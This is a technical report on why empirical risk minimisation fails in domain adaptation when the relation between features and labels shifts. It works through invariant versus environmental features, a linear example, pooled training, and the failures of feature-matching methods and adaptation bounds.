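# Failures of empirical risk minimisation in domain adaptation when conditional label distributions shift

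## What changes between source and target

Domain adaptation is the part of machine learning that deals with models trained on data from one distribution and used on data from another. Ordinary supervised learning assumes the two distributions are the same. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a spam filter that a provider trains on its current users' mail and then wants to use for a new user, who receives different mail. The current users' mail is the source, the distribution that supplies the labelled training data. The new user's mail is the target, the distribution on which the provider will use the model. Each is a domain, meaning a joint distribution of features x (here the contents of a message) and a label y (spam or not).

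The filter can fail for the new user in two ways. The user may receive kinds of message that are rare in the source data, in which case more source examples of those kinds would help. Or the user may want to keep newsletters that everyone else marks as spam. More source data does not help in this second case, because the added examples are labelled the way the old users would label them. Ben-David and colleagues set this case aside by assuming that users mostly agree on what spam is. This report covers the failures that occur when that assumption does not hold.

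### Risk, and what minimising it finds

A model h turns features into a prediction h(x), and a loss is a penalty for one prediction. The loss here is the squared loss, (h(x) − y)². (Some papers halve it, which changes the numbers but no ranking.) The risk of a model is its expected loss over a domain, so every model has a source risk and a target risk. Nobody holds the whole source distribution, so training works with the empirical risk instead, the average loss on n training samples:

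(1/n) Σ (h(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing the model with the lowest average loss on the training data. Pooled training is ERM on the merged data of several domains.

It helps to know what ERM is heading for. Write m(x) = E[y|x] for the regression function, the expected label given the features. For any model h,

E[(h(x) − y)²] = E[(h(x) − m(x))²] + E[(m(x) − y)²].

The cross term vanishes because y − m(x) averages to zero at every x. The last term is noise that no choice of h affects, and the first is zero only if h agrees with m wherever the domain puts any probability. So the regression function m has the lowest possible risk, and ERM with enough data and a flexible enough class of models approaches it. But every expectation in this identity is taken over one domain, so ERM on source data approaches the source's regression function, which may differ from the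 target's.

Excess risk is a model's risk minus a benchmark risk. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) use the lowest risk that any model in the class attains in the same domain as the benchmark. Excess risk in the target domain is then never negative. If the class contains the target's regression function, this excess risk equals the first term on the right-hand side of the identity, with the expectation taken over the target.

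### Covariate, label and conditional shift

A joint distribution factors in two ways, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y), and the standard kinds of shift differ in which factor stays fixed.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of the features changes but p(y|x) does not. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a section of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then applied to cartoons. The usual correction weights each training example by the ratio of its feature density in the target to that in the source. Estimating this ratio requires no target labels, but the source must contain some examples of everything the target contains. A training set of only photographs does not meet this requirement, because it has no cartoons to weight more heavily.

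Under label shift, the frequencies of the labels change while p(x|y), the way each class looks, does not. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a pneumonia predictor trained on data in which 0.1% of patients are ill. In January, it flags 5% of patients. A symptom now implies a different probability of illness, even though the disease may look the same. Suppose 80% of pneumonia patients cough and 10% of other patients do. The probability that a patient with a cough has pneumonia is then 0.8% if 0.1% of patients are ill, and about 30% if 5% are.

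Label shift usually changes p(y|x) as well, but one unknown frequency per class accounts for the whole change. Lipton and colleagues recover these frequencies without target labels. They take the classifier's confusion matrix from the source (how often it predicts each class for each true class) and solve for the class frequencies that would produce the distribution of its predictions on the target.

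Conditional shift, also called concept shift or Y|X shift, is any change between domains in the distribution of the label given the features. For squared loss, the change that matters most is in the expectation E[y|x]. *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts* (2024) gives an example that uses US census data to predict the logarithm of a person's income. California and Puerto Rico differ a good deal in their economies, job markets and living costs, so people with the same schooling and occupation can have quite different incomes in the two places. Most other states resemble California more than Puerto Rico, so adding Puerto Rican records to a small Californian sample worsens predictions for most states, even though it enlarges the training set.

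Theory has mostly focused on changes in the features rather than changes in how labels depend on them. Ben-David and colleagues, whose 2010 bounds on target error founded much of the field, included a term for the difference between the two domains' labelling rules. They expected this term to be small in practice and focused on differences in the features. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) reports that a series of later bounds refined the measurement of covariate shift with the same focus. The expectation looks doubtful, at least for tabular data. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined natural shifts in five tabular datasets with 86,000 model configurations and found that shifts in y given x were the most common.

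### How much of the target the learner sees

How a learner can handle a shift depends on the target data available. In unsupervised adaptation, the learner has labelled source data and unlabelled target data, such as the new user's inbox with no messages marked. In supervised adaptation, it also has a few target labels, as when the user has begun to mark messages by hand. In domain generalisation, it has no target data, as when the provider must ship one filter to users whose mail it has never seen.

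Unlabelled data help substantially with covariate shift and label shift, as the two corrections above show, but they may not help at all with an arbitrary conditional shift. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the extreme case, in which the images stay the same but the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped. A learner that sees only the images cannot detect the change. Adapting without target labels therefore requires an assumption about what stays the same, and most of this literature makes that assumption about particular features.

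### Invariant and environmental features

The standard illustration comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), in which a commercial image-recognition service labelled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For cows on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no cow. The paper also reports a more systematic test with camera traps, the fixed cameras that biologists use to monitor wildlife. A classifier trained on images from some locations misclassified 19% of animal images at those locations and 41% at new ones, although the species and the region were the same. The overall mix of species was also similar, so label shift probably does not explain the gap. The experiment does not separate the other two kinds of shift, because a new location brings both unfamiliar backgrounds and new associations between backgrounds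 and animals.

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, describe a thought experiment about telling cows from camels. Most cows in the training pictures stand on grass and most camels on sand, so a network can reach a low training error by classifying the background. Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, simplify the example to two features, the shape of the animal's back and the colour of the background, and consider two datasets in which 60% and 90% of the camels stand on sand. If we also assume that there are as many cows as camels, and that cows stand on grass in the same proportions, then an animal on sand is a camel with probability 0.6 in the first dataset and 0.9 in the second. On a farm that keeps both animals on the same ground, the background carries no information about the animal. The probability that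 an animal with a humped back is a camel is the same in all three settings.

Background colour is an environmental feature, meaning that its relation to the label varies between domains. Back shape is an invariant feature, one given which the label has the same distribution in every domain considered. ERM does not favour invariant features over environmental ones. Fan and colleagues point out that the background improves prediction within any single domain, because it helps to predict the part of the label that back shape leaves undetermined. Pooling the datasets also removes the only sign that the background is unreliable, the difference between 60% and 90%, because it discards the record of which domain each picture came from.

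The definitions apply equally to raw inputs and to learned representations, so which kind of shift a problem has can depend on what counts as the features. A cow on a beach is still a cow, so if the features are all the pixels, the label given the picture has not changed and the shift is covariate. Conditional shift appears once the model works with a summary of the picture, such as an imperfect reading of the animal's back together with a background colour.

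The idea of looking for invariant features came from causal inference. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015, journal version 2016), Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen started from the fact that a variable's distribution given all its direct causes stays the same when an experimenter intervenes only on other parts of the system. They used this to find causes by testing which sets of variables give the same regression in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues wanted the same stability for prediction from inputs such as pixels, for which a causal graph makes little sense. Their method, invariant risk minimisation, looks for a representation of the data on which one predictor is optimal in all source domains at once.

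Invariant features need not be causes. Kostin and colleagues give the example of predicting skin cancer in two patient populations with different skin tones. The causes of the disease form an invariant set. Adding a symptom that presents the same way in both populations keeps the set invariant and may improve the prediction considerably. An invariant set can also predict poorly. Arjovsky and colleagues note that the empty set of features gives an invariant but weak prediction.

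The second benchmark for excess risk is the invariant predictor, which is the best predictor that uses only the invariant features. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022) measure target risk against it in *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization*. This excess risk can be negative, because an environmental feature may be informative in the target, and a model that happens to use it correctly does better than the invariant predictor.

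### A linear example

A model with two features is enough to show all of this. Let u, z and w be independent standard normal variables, and let

y = u + z and v = kz + w.

The learner predicts y from u and v. In the cow example, u corresponds to the shape of the cow's back and v to the background. The variable z is the part of the label y that u misses, and v is a noisy measurement of z. The number k sets the strength and sign of the relationship between v and z, and it is the only thing that differs between domains.

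Since z is independent of u and has mean zero, E[y|u] = u, whatever k is. The whole distribution of y given u is also fixed, and it is normal with mean u and variance 1. So u is an invariant feature, and the invariant predictor is u itself.

Now add v. Because u is independent of both z and v, it has no bearing on z, and E[y|u,v] = u + E[z|v]. The variables z and v are jointly normal with mean zero, so E[z|v] is v times the covariance of z and v divided by the variance of v. The covariance is k and the variance is k² + 1. Hence

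E[y|u,v] = u + kv/(k² + 1),

which depends on k.

| k | Best prediction from u | Best prediction from u and v |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | u | u + 0.4v |
| 1 | u | u + 0.5v |
| 1/2 | u | u + 0.4v |
| 0 | u | u |
| −1 | u | u − 0.5v |

For a case with u = 1 and v = 2, the best prediction is 2 if the domain has k = 1, and 0 if it has k = −1. The invariant predictor gives 1 in both domains.

The rows for k = 2 and k = 1/2 have the same regression function, but the variance of y given u and v, which is 1/(k² + 1), is 0.2 in the first and 0.8 in the second. The distribution of the label given the features therefore shifts between these domains with no change in its mean, so the same model is best for both under squared loss. At k = 0 the feature v is pure noise, and the two benchmarks for excess risk coincide. Yang and colleagues assume a target of this type, with environmental features uncorrelated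 with the noise in the label, when they compare training methods. For any nonzero k, the best target model uses v, which the invariant predictor ignores.

Arjovsky and colleagues give a similar example, in which the second feature is the label plus noise and the domains differ in a variance σ². In a regression on both features, the best weight on the second is 10/11 when σ² is 10 and 20/21 when it is 20, so a model fitted to either source domain relies heavily on that feature. Regressing on the first feature alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both domains.

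The domains with k = 1 and k = −1 are the linear counterpart of the swapped cats and dogs. In both domains, u and v are independent normal variables with variances 1 and 2, and y is normal with variance 2, so there is neither covariate shift nor a change in the label distribution. Only the sign of the relation between v and y differs, and no amount of unlabelled target data would reveal this difference.

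## How much a model fitted to the source loses in the target

The best model gives v a weight of 0.5 for a source with k = 1 and −0.5 for a target with k = −1. A short calculation, which works for any number of features, gives the loss from using the source model in the target.

### The bias formula

Suppose that all variables have mean zero and that in every domain

y = b\*′x + z.

The vector of features is x, the invariant predictor is b\*′x, where b\* gives weight only to invariant features, and z is the label minus b\*′x. The invariant features are uncorrelated with z, but other features may be correlated with it, to a degree that differs between domains. Eₛ and Eₜ are expectations in the source and the target, and Cₛ = Eₛ[xx′] and Cₜ = Eₜ[xx′] are the corresponding covariance matrices of the features.

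The linear model b with the lowest source risk satisfies Cₛb = Eₛ[xy], and the right-hand side equals Cₛb\* + Eₛ[xz]. If no feature is a linear combination of the others, Cₛ has an inverse, and the best linear source model is b\* + d with

d = Cₛ⁻¹ Eₛ[xz].

Fan and colleagues write the best linear model of each domain as the invariant predictor plus a vector d. Least squares adds d to predict part of z, the residual of the invariant predictor, so d is nonzero in the source whenever any feature is correlated with z there. It can also change the weights of the invariant features. In one of their examples, the label is x₁ plus noise of variance 0.5, and a second feature x₂ is s times the label plus noise of variance 1. The invariant predictor is x₁, but when s = 1 the best linear model is (2/3)x₁ + (1/3)x₂.

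In the target, the source model's error is d′x − z. Its mean square is

Eₜ[z²] + d′Cₜd − 2d′Eₜ[xz],

and Eₜ[z²] is the target risk of the invariant predictor. So the source model's excess risk over the invariant predictor is

d′Cₜd − 2d′Eₜ[xz].

The first term is the variance, in the target, of d′x, the part that the source model adds. It is never negative, so it can only raise the risk. The second term lowers the risk by twice the covariance of d′x and z in the target. In the source, Eₛ[xz] = Cₛd, so the corresponding reduction is exactly twice the increase from the first term, and adding d′x lowers the risk by d′Cₛd. This relation need not hold in the target. The reduction may be too small to offset the increase, and if the covariance has changed sign, the second term also raises the risk.

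This expression depends only on the two distributions, not on the number of source samples. A larger source sample only gives a better estimate of d, the part that causes the loss. The loss is therefore a bias that remains even with an infinite sample.

A more flexible class of models does not remove the loss in the target. If a model has learned the source's regression function mₛ exactly, its target risk exceeds the lowest possible one by Eₜ[(mₛ(x) − mₜ(x))²], whatever shape the two functions have. Jia and Bradic (2026) warn in *Multi-environment Invariance Learning with Missing Data* that models which use every correlation in their training domain tend to perform poorly when the spurious correlations change.

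### When the source model still wins

In the running example, x = (u, v) and b\* = (1, 0). The covariance matrix of the features has 1 and k² + 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and E[xz] = (0, k). A source with k = 1 therefore gives d = (0, 1/2), and the source model is u + v/2. In a target with some other k, its risk is

1 + (k² + 1)/4 − k.

| Target k | Risk of u | Risk of the source model u + v/2 | Risk of the target's own best model |
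|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

At k = −1, the source model does worse than a model that always predicts 0, which has a risk of 2 because y has variance 2 in every domain.

The source model has a lower risk than u when (k² + 1)/4 < k, which holds for k between 2 − √3 and 2 + √3, or about 0.27 and 3.73. The lower limit is above zero because a weight of 0.5 is far too large when v carries little information about z. At k = 0.2, that information has the right sign, but the noise in v adds more to the risk than the information removes. The upper limit is perhaps more surprising, since v becomes a better measurement of z as k grows. But at k = 5, v/2 equals 2.5z plus noise, so the source model overshoots. Its risk is then the same as at k = −1, while the best model for the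 target has a risk of only 0.04.

The target's best weight on v is k/(k² + 1). The source model, which gives v a weight of 0.5, has lower target loss than a model that gives v zero weight exactly when this best weight exceeds 0.25. Squared loss rises symmetrically on either side of the best weight, so weights of 0 and 0.5 give equal loss when the best weight is 0.25.

The general comparison uses the target's own correction, dₜ = Cₜ⁻¹Eₜ[xz]. Relative to the best linear model for the target, the source model has an excess risk of (d − dₜ)′Cₜ(d − dₜ), and the invariant predictor has an excess risk of dₜ′Cₜdₜ. At k = −1, these are 2 and 0.5. The invariant predictor is therefore much better than the source model there, but it still has twice the risk of the best linear model, which accounts for how v behaves in the target.

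*Learning When the Concept Shifts* (Dharmakeerthi, Hur and Liang, 2024) derives the same kind of comparison from a causal model. An unobserved factor affects both the features and the label, and its distribution differs between source and target, as it might when a model of economic output is fitted to rural regions and used in urban ones. The features also have a stable component, confined to directions that the hidden factor does not affect, and the invariant model uses only those directions. The paper shows that the invariant model has lower target risk than the source model exactly when it is closer to the target's best model. Its distance from that best model includes any signal lost with the discarded directions, so invariance can raise target risk more here than in the running example.

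Suppose the discarded directions carry no signal of their own, and let a be the hidden factor's share of the variance in those directions. The condition then reduces to aₛ > 2aₜ, so the invariant model does better in the target only if this share falls by more than half between source and target. If the share rises, the source model always does better. This setting favours the source model more than the running example does, because the hidden factor's effect on the label keeps its sign, so a reversal like the one from k = 1 to k = −1 cannot occur.

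Dharmakeerthi and colleagues also point out that the density-ratio weighting used for covariate shift does not correct the bias. The features do not shift between k = 1 and k = −1, so every weight equals 1 and the weighting leaves the model unchanged.

The invariant predictor, b\*, has the lowest worst-case risk of any linear model over a family of distributions defined by Fan and colleagues. The family contains all distributions that share the same expected label given the invariant features and keep the relevant variances below some bound. Fan and colleagues also prove that, if the bound is large enough, any linear model that uses other features is the best possible predictor in some member of the family. A model's reliance on unstable features therefore cannot be detected from a single domain's data, and the distance between that domain's best model and the invariant predictor can be arbitrarily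 large.

Whether to guard against the worst case depends on the target. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses the cows and camels example, with 95% of the animals on their usual background in one dataset and 70% in another. A model that ignores the background is best if the target has no animals on their usual background, but it may lose accuracy in any target where more than half of them are. The running example suggests that a feature must be somewhat more than barely informative to improve accuracy, since a model that gives it a fixed weight also adds its noise to the predictions.

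### What more source data changes

With a finite sample, least squares returns b\* + d + e, where e is an estimation error. In the running example e averages to zero, so the expected target risk is the risk of b\* + d plus an extra amount,

σₛ² tr(CₜCₛ⁻¹)/(n − p − 1),

where σₛ² is the source risk of the best source model, p is the number of features, n is the number of samples, and tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For a source with k = 1 and a target with k = −1, the two covariance matrices are equal, the trace is 2 and σₛ² is 0.5, so the extra risk is 1/(n − 3). That is about 0.01 for 100 samples and 0.001 for 1,000. The excess risk of 1.5 over the invariant predictor stays where it was.

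The same separation holds in a setting much further from classical regression. *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (2024) studies linear models that fit every training label exactly with the smallest possible coefficient norm. Their expected excess risk over the target's best model includes the same bias as above, the squared gap between the source and target coefficients, weighted by the target's covariance matrix. Separate terms account for label noise and for the failure to recover the source coefficients from a finite sample. A cross term can have either sign, so a model that recovers the source coefficients imperfectly is sometimes closer to the target's best model than one that recovers them exactly.

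Under a strong enough shift, more source data increases the error on the target. In *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*, Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2024) analyse ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the size of the coefficients. They choose the best penalty for the source and let the number of features grow in proportion to the number of samples. With no data the model predicts zero, and as data accumulate its coefficients move towards those of the source.

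If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances, the effect of more source data on the target risk depends on how far the target's coefficient vector extends in the direction of the source's. More data always lowers the risk if this distance is more than half the length of the source's vector, and always raises it if it is less. Label noise affects how fast the risk changes but not the threshold. If the coefficient vector keeps its length and changes direction, the threshold is an angle of 60 degrees. If some features keep their effect in the target while the others lose theirs entirely, the threshold is reached when half of the features keep it. The factor of one half arises as it does in the running example, except that the source model is now compared with a prediction of zero.

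When features have unequal variances, a model needs more data to learn the effects of those that vary little. If the shift affects only these features, the target risk can fall while the model learns the stable effects, then rise as it learns the shifted ones. If a strong shift affects the features that vary a lot, the risk can rise first and then fall. Falling target risk is therefore weak evidence that more data will reduce it further.

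Nguyen and colleagues tested the theory in two experiments. In the first, they trained transformers to do linear regression in 32 dimensions from example pairs supplied as input, then had them predict the label of a point that followed different coefficients from the examples. More examples improved the prediction under a mild shift and worsened it under a strong one, in close numerical agreement with the formula. In the second, they trained logistic regression on up to 60,000 images from standard datasets of handwritten digits and clothing. They split the images into principal components (uncorrelated directions of variation) and shuffled the lower-variance components among the test images, which removed their relation to the label. When few components remained intact, classifiers trained on more data had lower test accuracy. The experiments support the mechanism, but both shifts are artificial,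 so I would not infer from them how often shifts in practice are strong enough to cross the threshold.

### Pooled training

An obvious remedy for a misleading source domain is to add others. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) distinguishes a linear model's pooled risk, which aggregates its performance over the observed domains, from its risk difference, which compares its performance between them. Ordinary least squares on pooled data minimises the pooled risk and ignores the risk difference.

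With equally many samples from each source domain, pooled least squares approaches b\* + d̄, where

d̄ = (average of the domains' E[xx′])⁻¹ (average of the domains' E[xz]).

Fan and colleagues prove that the distance between this limit and b\* is proportional, up to constants, to the length of the averaged vector E[xz]. They also prove that the fitted coefficients differ from the limit by an estimation error of order √(p/N), where N is the total number of samples over all domains. Pooling more data therefore reduces the estimation error, but the bias disappears only if the domains' correlations with z cancel. They add that the problem persists for penalised least squares.

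With two sources, at k = 1 and k = 0.5, the covariance of v with z averages 0.75 and the variance of v averages 1.625, so pooled training gives v a weight of 0.75/1.625, or about 0.46. At k = −1 the pooled model has a risk of 2.35, only slightly below the 2.5 of the model fitted to k = 1 alone. Ordinary validation on fresh data from the two sources would not reveal this problem, because the pooled model's risks there are about 0.50 and 0.80, both lower than the invariant predictor's risk of 1.

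If the sources have k = 1 and k = −1 in equal proportions, the covariances cancel, v gets a weight of zero, and pooled training happens to find the invariant predictor. This result depends on the mixture as well as on the domains. Jia and Bradic make this dependence explicit by writing the pooled loss with a weight for each domain. If three quarters of the data come from the domain with k = 1, v gets a weight of 0.25 and the risk at k = −1 is 1.625. Even including some target data in the pool may change little. If 5% of the samples come from k = −1 and the rest from k = 1, the weight on v is still 0.45.

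Variety among the sources helps a little. Two sources with k = 2 and k = 0 give v a weight of 1/3, whereas two with k = 1 give it a weight of 1/2, although the average k is the same. Variation in k makes v vary more in the pooled data, which lowers its weight. But the weight reaches zero only if k averages to zero, and there is usually no reason to expect that. For example, people who collect data from places where cows stand on grass seldom collect it from as many places where cows avoid grass. The estimator that Fan and colleagues propose avoids this averaging by keeping the domains separate.

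### Features that add bias and features that add only variance

Only some superfluous features are dangerous in this way. Gu and colleagues divide the features outside the invariant set into two groups, according to their covariance with z in the pooled data. They call features with nonzero covariance endogenously spurious, such as background colour in the cow and camel problem. Including one makes the estimate inconsistent, meaning that it approaches the wrong coefficients even as the data grows without limit. They call features with zero covariance exogenously spurious, and their example is the temperature or the time at which someone took the photograph. Including one of these usually causes no bias and adds only an error of order n^(−1/2) to the coefficients, which produces an excess risk of order 1/n.

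In the running example, v is in the second group if the source has k = 0. Least squares on u and v then converges to the invariant predictor. With 100 samples and a target that also has k = 0, its expected excess risk over that predictor is about 0.02, compared with about 0.01 for least squares on u alone. This difference vanishes as the sample grows. If the source has k = 1 and the target has k = −1, leaving v out lowers the expected target risk by about 1.5 at any sample size.

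Which group a feature belongs to depends on the dataset. With equal numbers of samples from k = 1 and k = −1, v counts as exogenously spurious, even though it is strongly correlated with z in both domains, and a change in the mixture would move it to the other group. Also, an error due to variance alone is not always small. The trace in the formula for the estimation error depends on the features' variances in the target relative to those in the source. If the source has k = 0 and the target has k = 10, the variance of v rises from 1 to 101, and the expected excess risk with 100 source samples is about 1.05. With 10,000 samples it falls to about 0.01, whereas an error due to bias would not shrink with more samples.

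A method that removes useless features can therefore look good for either of two reasons, and only one of them still matters when source data are plentiful. Yang and colleagues' comparison of training methods covers both. Their first theorem assumes that altered copies of a sample should keep the original label. Every error in that theorem is proportional to the label noise divided by the number of original samples, so the advantage of one method over another shrinks as data accumulate. In their second theorem, the alterations change the correct label, and augmented-data ERM has an additional error that remains at any sample size.

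## Testing whether the relation to the label has changed

A conditional shift can multiply a model's risk several times over, so it is worth detecting before using the model. In the running example, no test on features alone can detect the shift, because u and v have the same joint distribution at k = 1 and k = −1, while the risk of the source model u + v/2 rises from 0.5 at k = 1 to 2.5 at k = −1. Such a test would have been useful because target features usually cost less to collect than target labels.

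The usual corrections do nothing here because u and v have the same joint distribution in both domains. Density-ratio weights all equal 1. The source model's predictions are distributed identically in the two domains, so a correction for label shift detects no shift. Some methods penalise differences between the source and target distributions of a learned representation, but here that penalty is always zero.

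Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) state the general principle in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*. If two rules for the label both fit the labelled source data, the unlabelled target data and the learner's assumptions, but give different predictions in the target, the learner cannot determine the target labels from that data and those assumptions. If the assumptions allow k to change sign, u + v/2 and u − v/2 are two such rules for the target.

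### The adaptation bound

The best-known guarantee for unsupervised adaptation comes from Ben-David and colleagues and concerns classification into two classes. Write err_S(h) and err_T(h) for the probability that a classifier h is wrong in the source and in the target. For every h in the chosen class of classifiers,

err_T(h) ≤ err_S(h) + D + λ.

D, a distance between the two feature distributions, is the largest difference between source and target in how often two classifiers from the class disagree. The best joint error, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the class achieves.

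To prove the bound, let h\* be the classifier that attains λ. The target error of h is at most the target error of h\* plus the rate at which h and h\* disagree in the target. That rate is at most D higher than their disagreement rate in the source. In the source, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these three inequalities completes the proof.

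A learner can estimate err_S(h) from labelled source data and D from unlabelled data, provided the class of classifiers is not too rich, but it needs target labels to estimate λ. The same argument works for root-mean-square error, so the running example can show the effect of not knowing λ. The source model has a source error of √0.5, or 0.71, and D is zero. The best joint model for k = 1 and k = −1 is u, with an error of 1 in each domain, so λ is 2. The bound is then 2.71, and the true target error is 1.58. Had k stayed at 1, the source error and D would have been the same, but λ would have been 1.41 and the target error 0.71. The bound is correct in both cases, but λ is the only term that differs between them, and the learner cannot estimate it without target labels.

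### How feature matching fails

If λ is small and fixed, the obvious strategy is to minimise the other two terms. Feature matching does this by learning a representation φ(x) and a classifier on top of it, minimising the source error plus a penalty for any difference between the source and target distributions of φ(x). In a domain-adversarial neural network, for example, one part learns to tell source representations from target representations, and the rest learns to prevent this.

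Arjovsky and colleagues point out that λ depends on the representation, although people who use the bound to justify matching often treat it as a constant. Restricting the classifiers to those that work through φ never increases D, but Johansson and colleagues prove that it can only raise λ or leave it unchanged, because fewer classifiers are left to choose from.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, construct a case in which λ goes from its best possible value to one that makes the bound useless. In the source, the single feature x is uniform between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 when x is above −1/2. In the target, x is uniform between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 when x is below 3/2. A classifier that predicts 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 is right everywhere in both domains, so λ starts at zero.

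Now suppose the representation adds 1 to every source point and subtracts 1 from every target point. Both domains become uniform between 0 and 1, so they match perfectly. But the source points with label 1 now lie above 1/2, and the target points with label 1 lie below it. Any prediction at a given point is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so a classifier's source and target errors always add up to 1. Reducing the source error therefore raises the target error by the same amount, and a classifier with zero source error is wrong about every target example.

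The original problem may have no conditional shift, since one rule labels both domains correctly, but the representation created one. Johansson and colleagues explain how this happens in general. The probability of a label given a representation value z is an average of p(y|x) over the inputs that φ maps to z, weighted by how common those inputs are in the domain. If φ merges inputs with different labels, and the two domains contain them in different proportions, then p(y|z) differs between domains even though p(y|x) does not. Only an invertible φ rules this out for all pairs of domains.

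They also give an example in which the learner cannot tell a good representation from a disastrous one. The features are the coordinates of a point in a square centred on zero, and the label is 1 when the second coordinate is positive. Source points fall in the upper left and lower right quarters, and target points in the lower left and upper right. A representation may keep only one coordinate. Each coordinate is uniformly distributed in both domains, so either representation matches the source and target distributions perfectly. Either also allows zero source error, because in the source the second coordinate is positive exactly when the first is negative. The training objective is therefore zero for both representations, even though in the target the rule based on the second coordinate is always right and the rule based on the first is always wrong.

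Matching also forces errors when the classes have different frequencies in the two domains. If φ(x) has the same distribution in both, any classifier that uses it predicts class 1 equally often in both. Its error in each domain is at least the gap between how often it predicts class 1 and how often class 1 occurs there, so the two errors add up to at least the difference between class 1's frequencies in the two domains. Matching has turned a label shift into a conditional shift, because p(y|φ(x)) must differ between the domains if φ(x) has the same distribution in both and y does not.

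Zhao and colleagues prove a version of this that also covers imperfect matching. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap:

err_S + err_T ≥ ½ (distance between label distributions − distance between representation distributions)².

The inequality holds whenever the two domains' label distributions are at least as far apart as their representation distributions, even if the source and target each have their own transformation. According to the paper, the bound is often loose. In the counterexample above, the lower bound is zero because both classes are equally common in both domains, but the source and target errors sum to 1.

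An appendix to *Invariant Risk Minimization* gives an example in which matching harms a classifier that needed no adaptation. Half the labels are 1 in the source, and 90% are 1 in the target. Nothing else differs, and a classifier trained on the source alone generalises to the target. After perfect matching, the sum of source and target errors is at least 0.07 by the inequality of Zhao and colleagues, and at least 0.4 by the direct argument. A matched classifier that makes no source errors therefore has a target accuracy of at most 60%. The appendix gives a maximum of 20%, which appears to be a slip. The matched classifier predicts 1 for half the target, and all of those predictions can be right, as can its predictions for the 10% of examples labelled 0.

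Zhao and colleagues looked for this effect by training domain-adversarial networks to transfer between three datasets of digit images with different class frequencies. In all four transfers they tried, target accuracy rose steeply for fewer than ten iterations and then drifted down, while source accuracy kept rising. The theory predicts this, but the decline alone does not identify the cause, because a representation that started to mix the classes together for some other reason would produce similar curves.

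Arjovsky and colleagues show that a natural repair, matching the distribution of φ(x) within each class, can fail under plain covariate shift. Their example has a discrete feature and a noisy binary label, and only the frequencies of the feature values change. The raw feature already gives an invariant predictor. But when some feature values become more common overall, they usually become more common among the examples labelled 1, so the feature's distribution within that class changes. For almost every pair of feature distributions, no informative representation satisfies the matching requirement.

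Matching can also penalise harmless differences. If the label rule is fixed and the source covers everything in the target, importance weighting is enough and the distributions need not match. Johansson and colleagues give two problems, one where the source covers the target and one where it does not. A popular matching penalty is larger for the first, which makes the solvable problem look harder.

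### Assumptions that make unlabelled data useful

Unlabelled data can still help, but only with an assumption that connects the features to the missing labels. In *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) assume that some informative function of the features, which they call a conditionally invariant component, has the same distribution given the label in every source domain and in the target. For an invariant feature, by contrast, the label has the same distribution given the feature in every domain. When the label distribution is the same everywhere, every conditionally invariant component is also an invariant feature. The converse does not hold, because an invariant feature's own distribution may change between domains. In the running example, the distribution of u does not change, so u satisfies both definitions.

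The same paper defines a label-flipping feature as one whose correlation with some class has opposite signs in source and target. The first coordinate in Johansson and colleagues' square is a label-flipping feature. So is v when k changes from 1 to −1, if the definition is applied to a numerical label instead of a class.

Wu and colleagues find conditionally invariant components by looking for features whose distribution within each class is the same across several labelled source domains. This approach also assumes that the sources vary in enough ways to expose the unstable features. In the paper's linear model, the number of source domains must grow at least in proportion to the number of directions in which the features can shift. The approach further assumes that whatever is stable across the sources is also stable in the target, which unlabelled data cannot confirm.

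Given a classifier g built on such components, it is possible to check any other classifier h without target labels. Suppose the class frequencies do not change. Then g has the same error in source and target, and in each domain the error of h differs from its rate of disagreement with g by at most the error of g. It follows that

err_T(h) ≥ err_S(h) + (target disagreement − source disagreement) − 2 err_S(g).

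For instance, if g is wrong 5% of the time, h is wrong 2% of the time in the source, and they disagree on 5% of inputs in the source but 60% in the target, then h must be wrong at least 47% of the time in the target. If g is too inaccurate overall, Wu and colleagues apply the same reasoning only to inputs on which g is confident. The resulting bound is tighter for those inputs but doesn't cover the rest.

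The check fails in the running example when the task is to predict the sign of y. The sign of u is wrong 25% of the time in every domain. The sign of u + v/2 is wrong 17% of the time at k = 1 and 41% at k = −1, but it disagrees with the sign of u equally often in both domains because the features have not changed. The lower bound on the target error of the sign of u + v/2 is 17% minus 50%, which is negative and therefore uninformative. The check is informative only when the invariant features nearly determine the label, so that g's predictions can be used in place of the missing labels.

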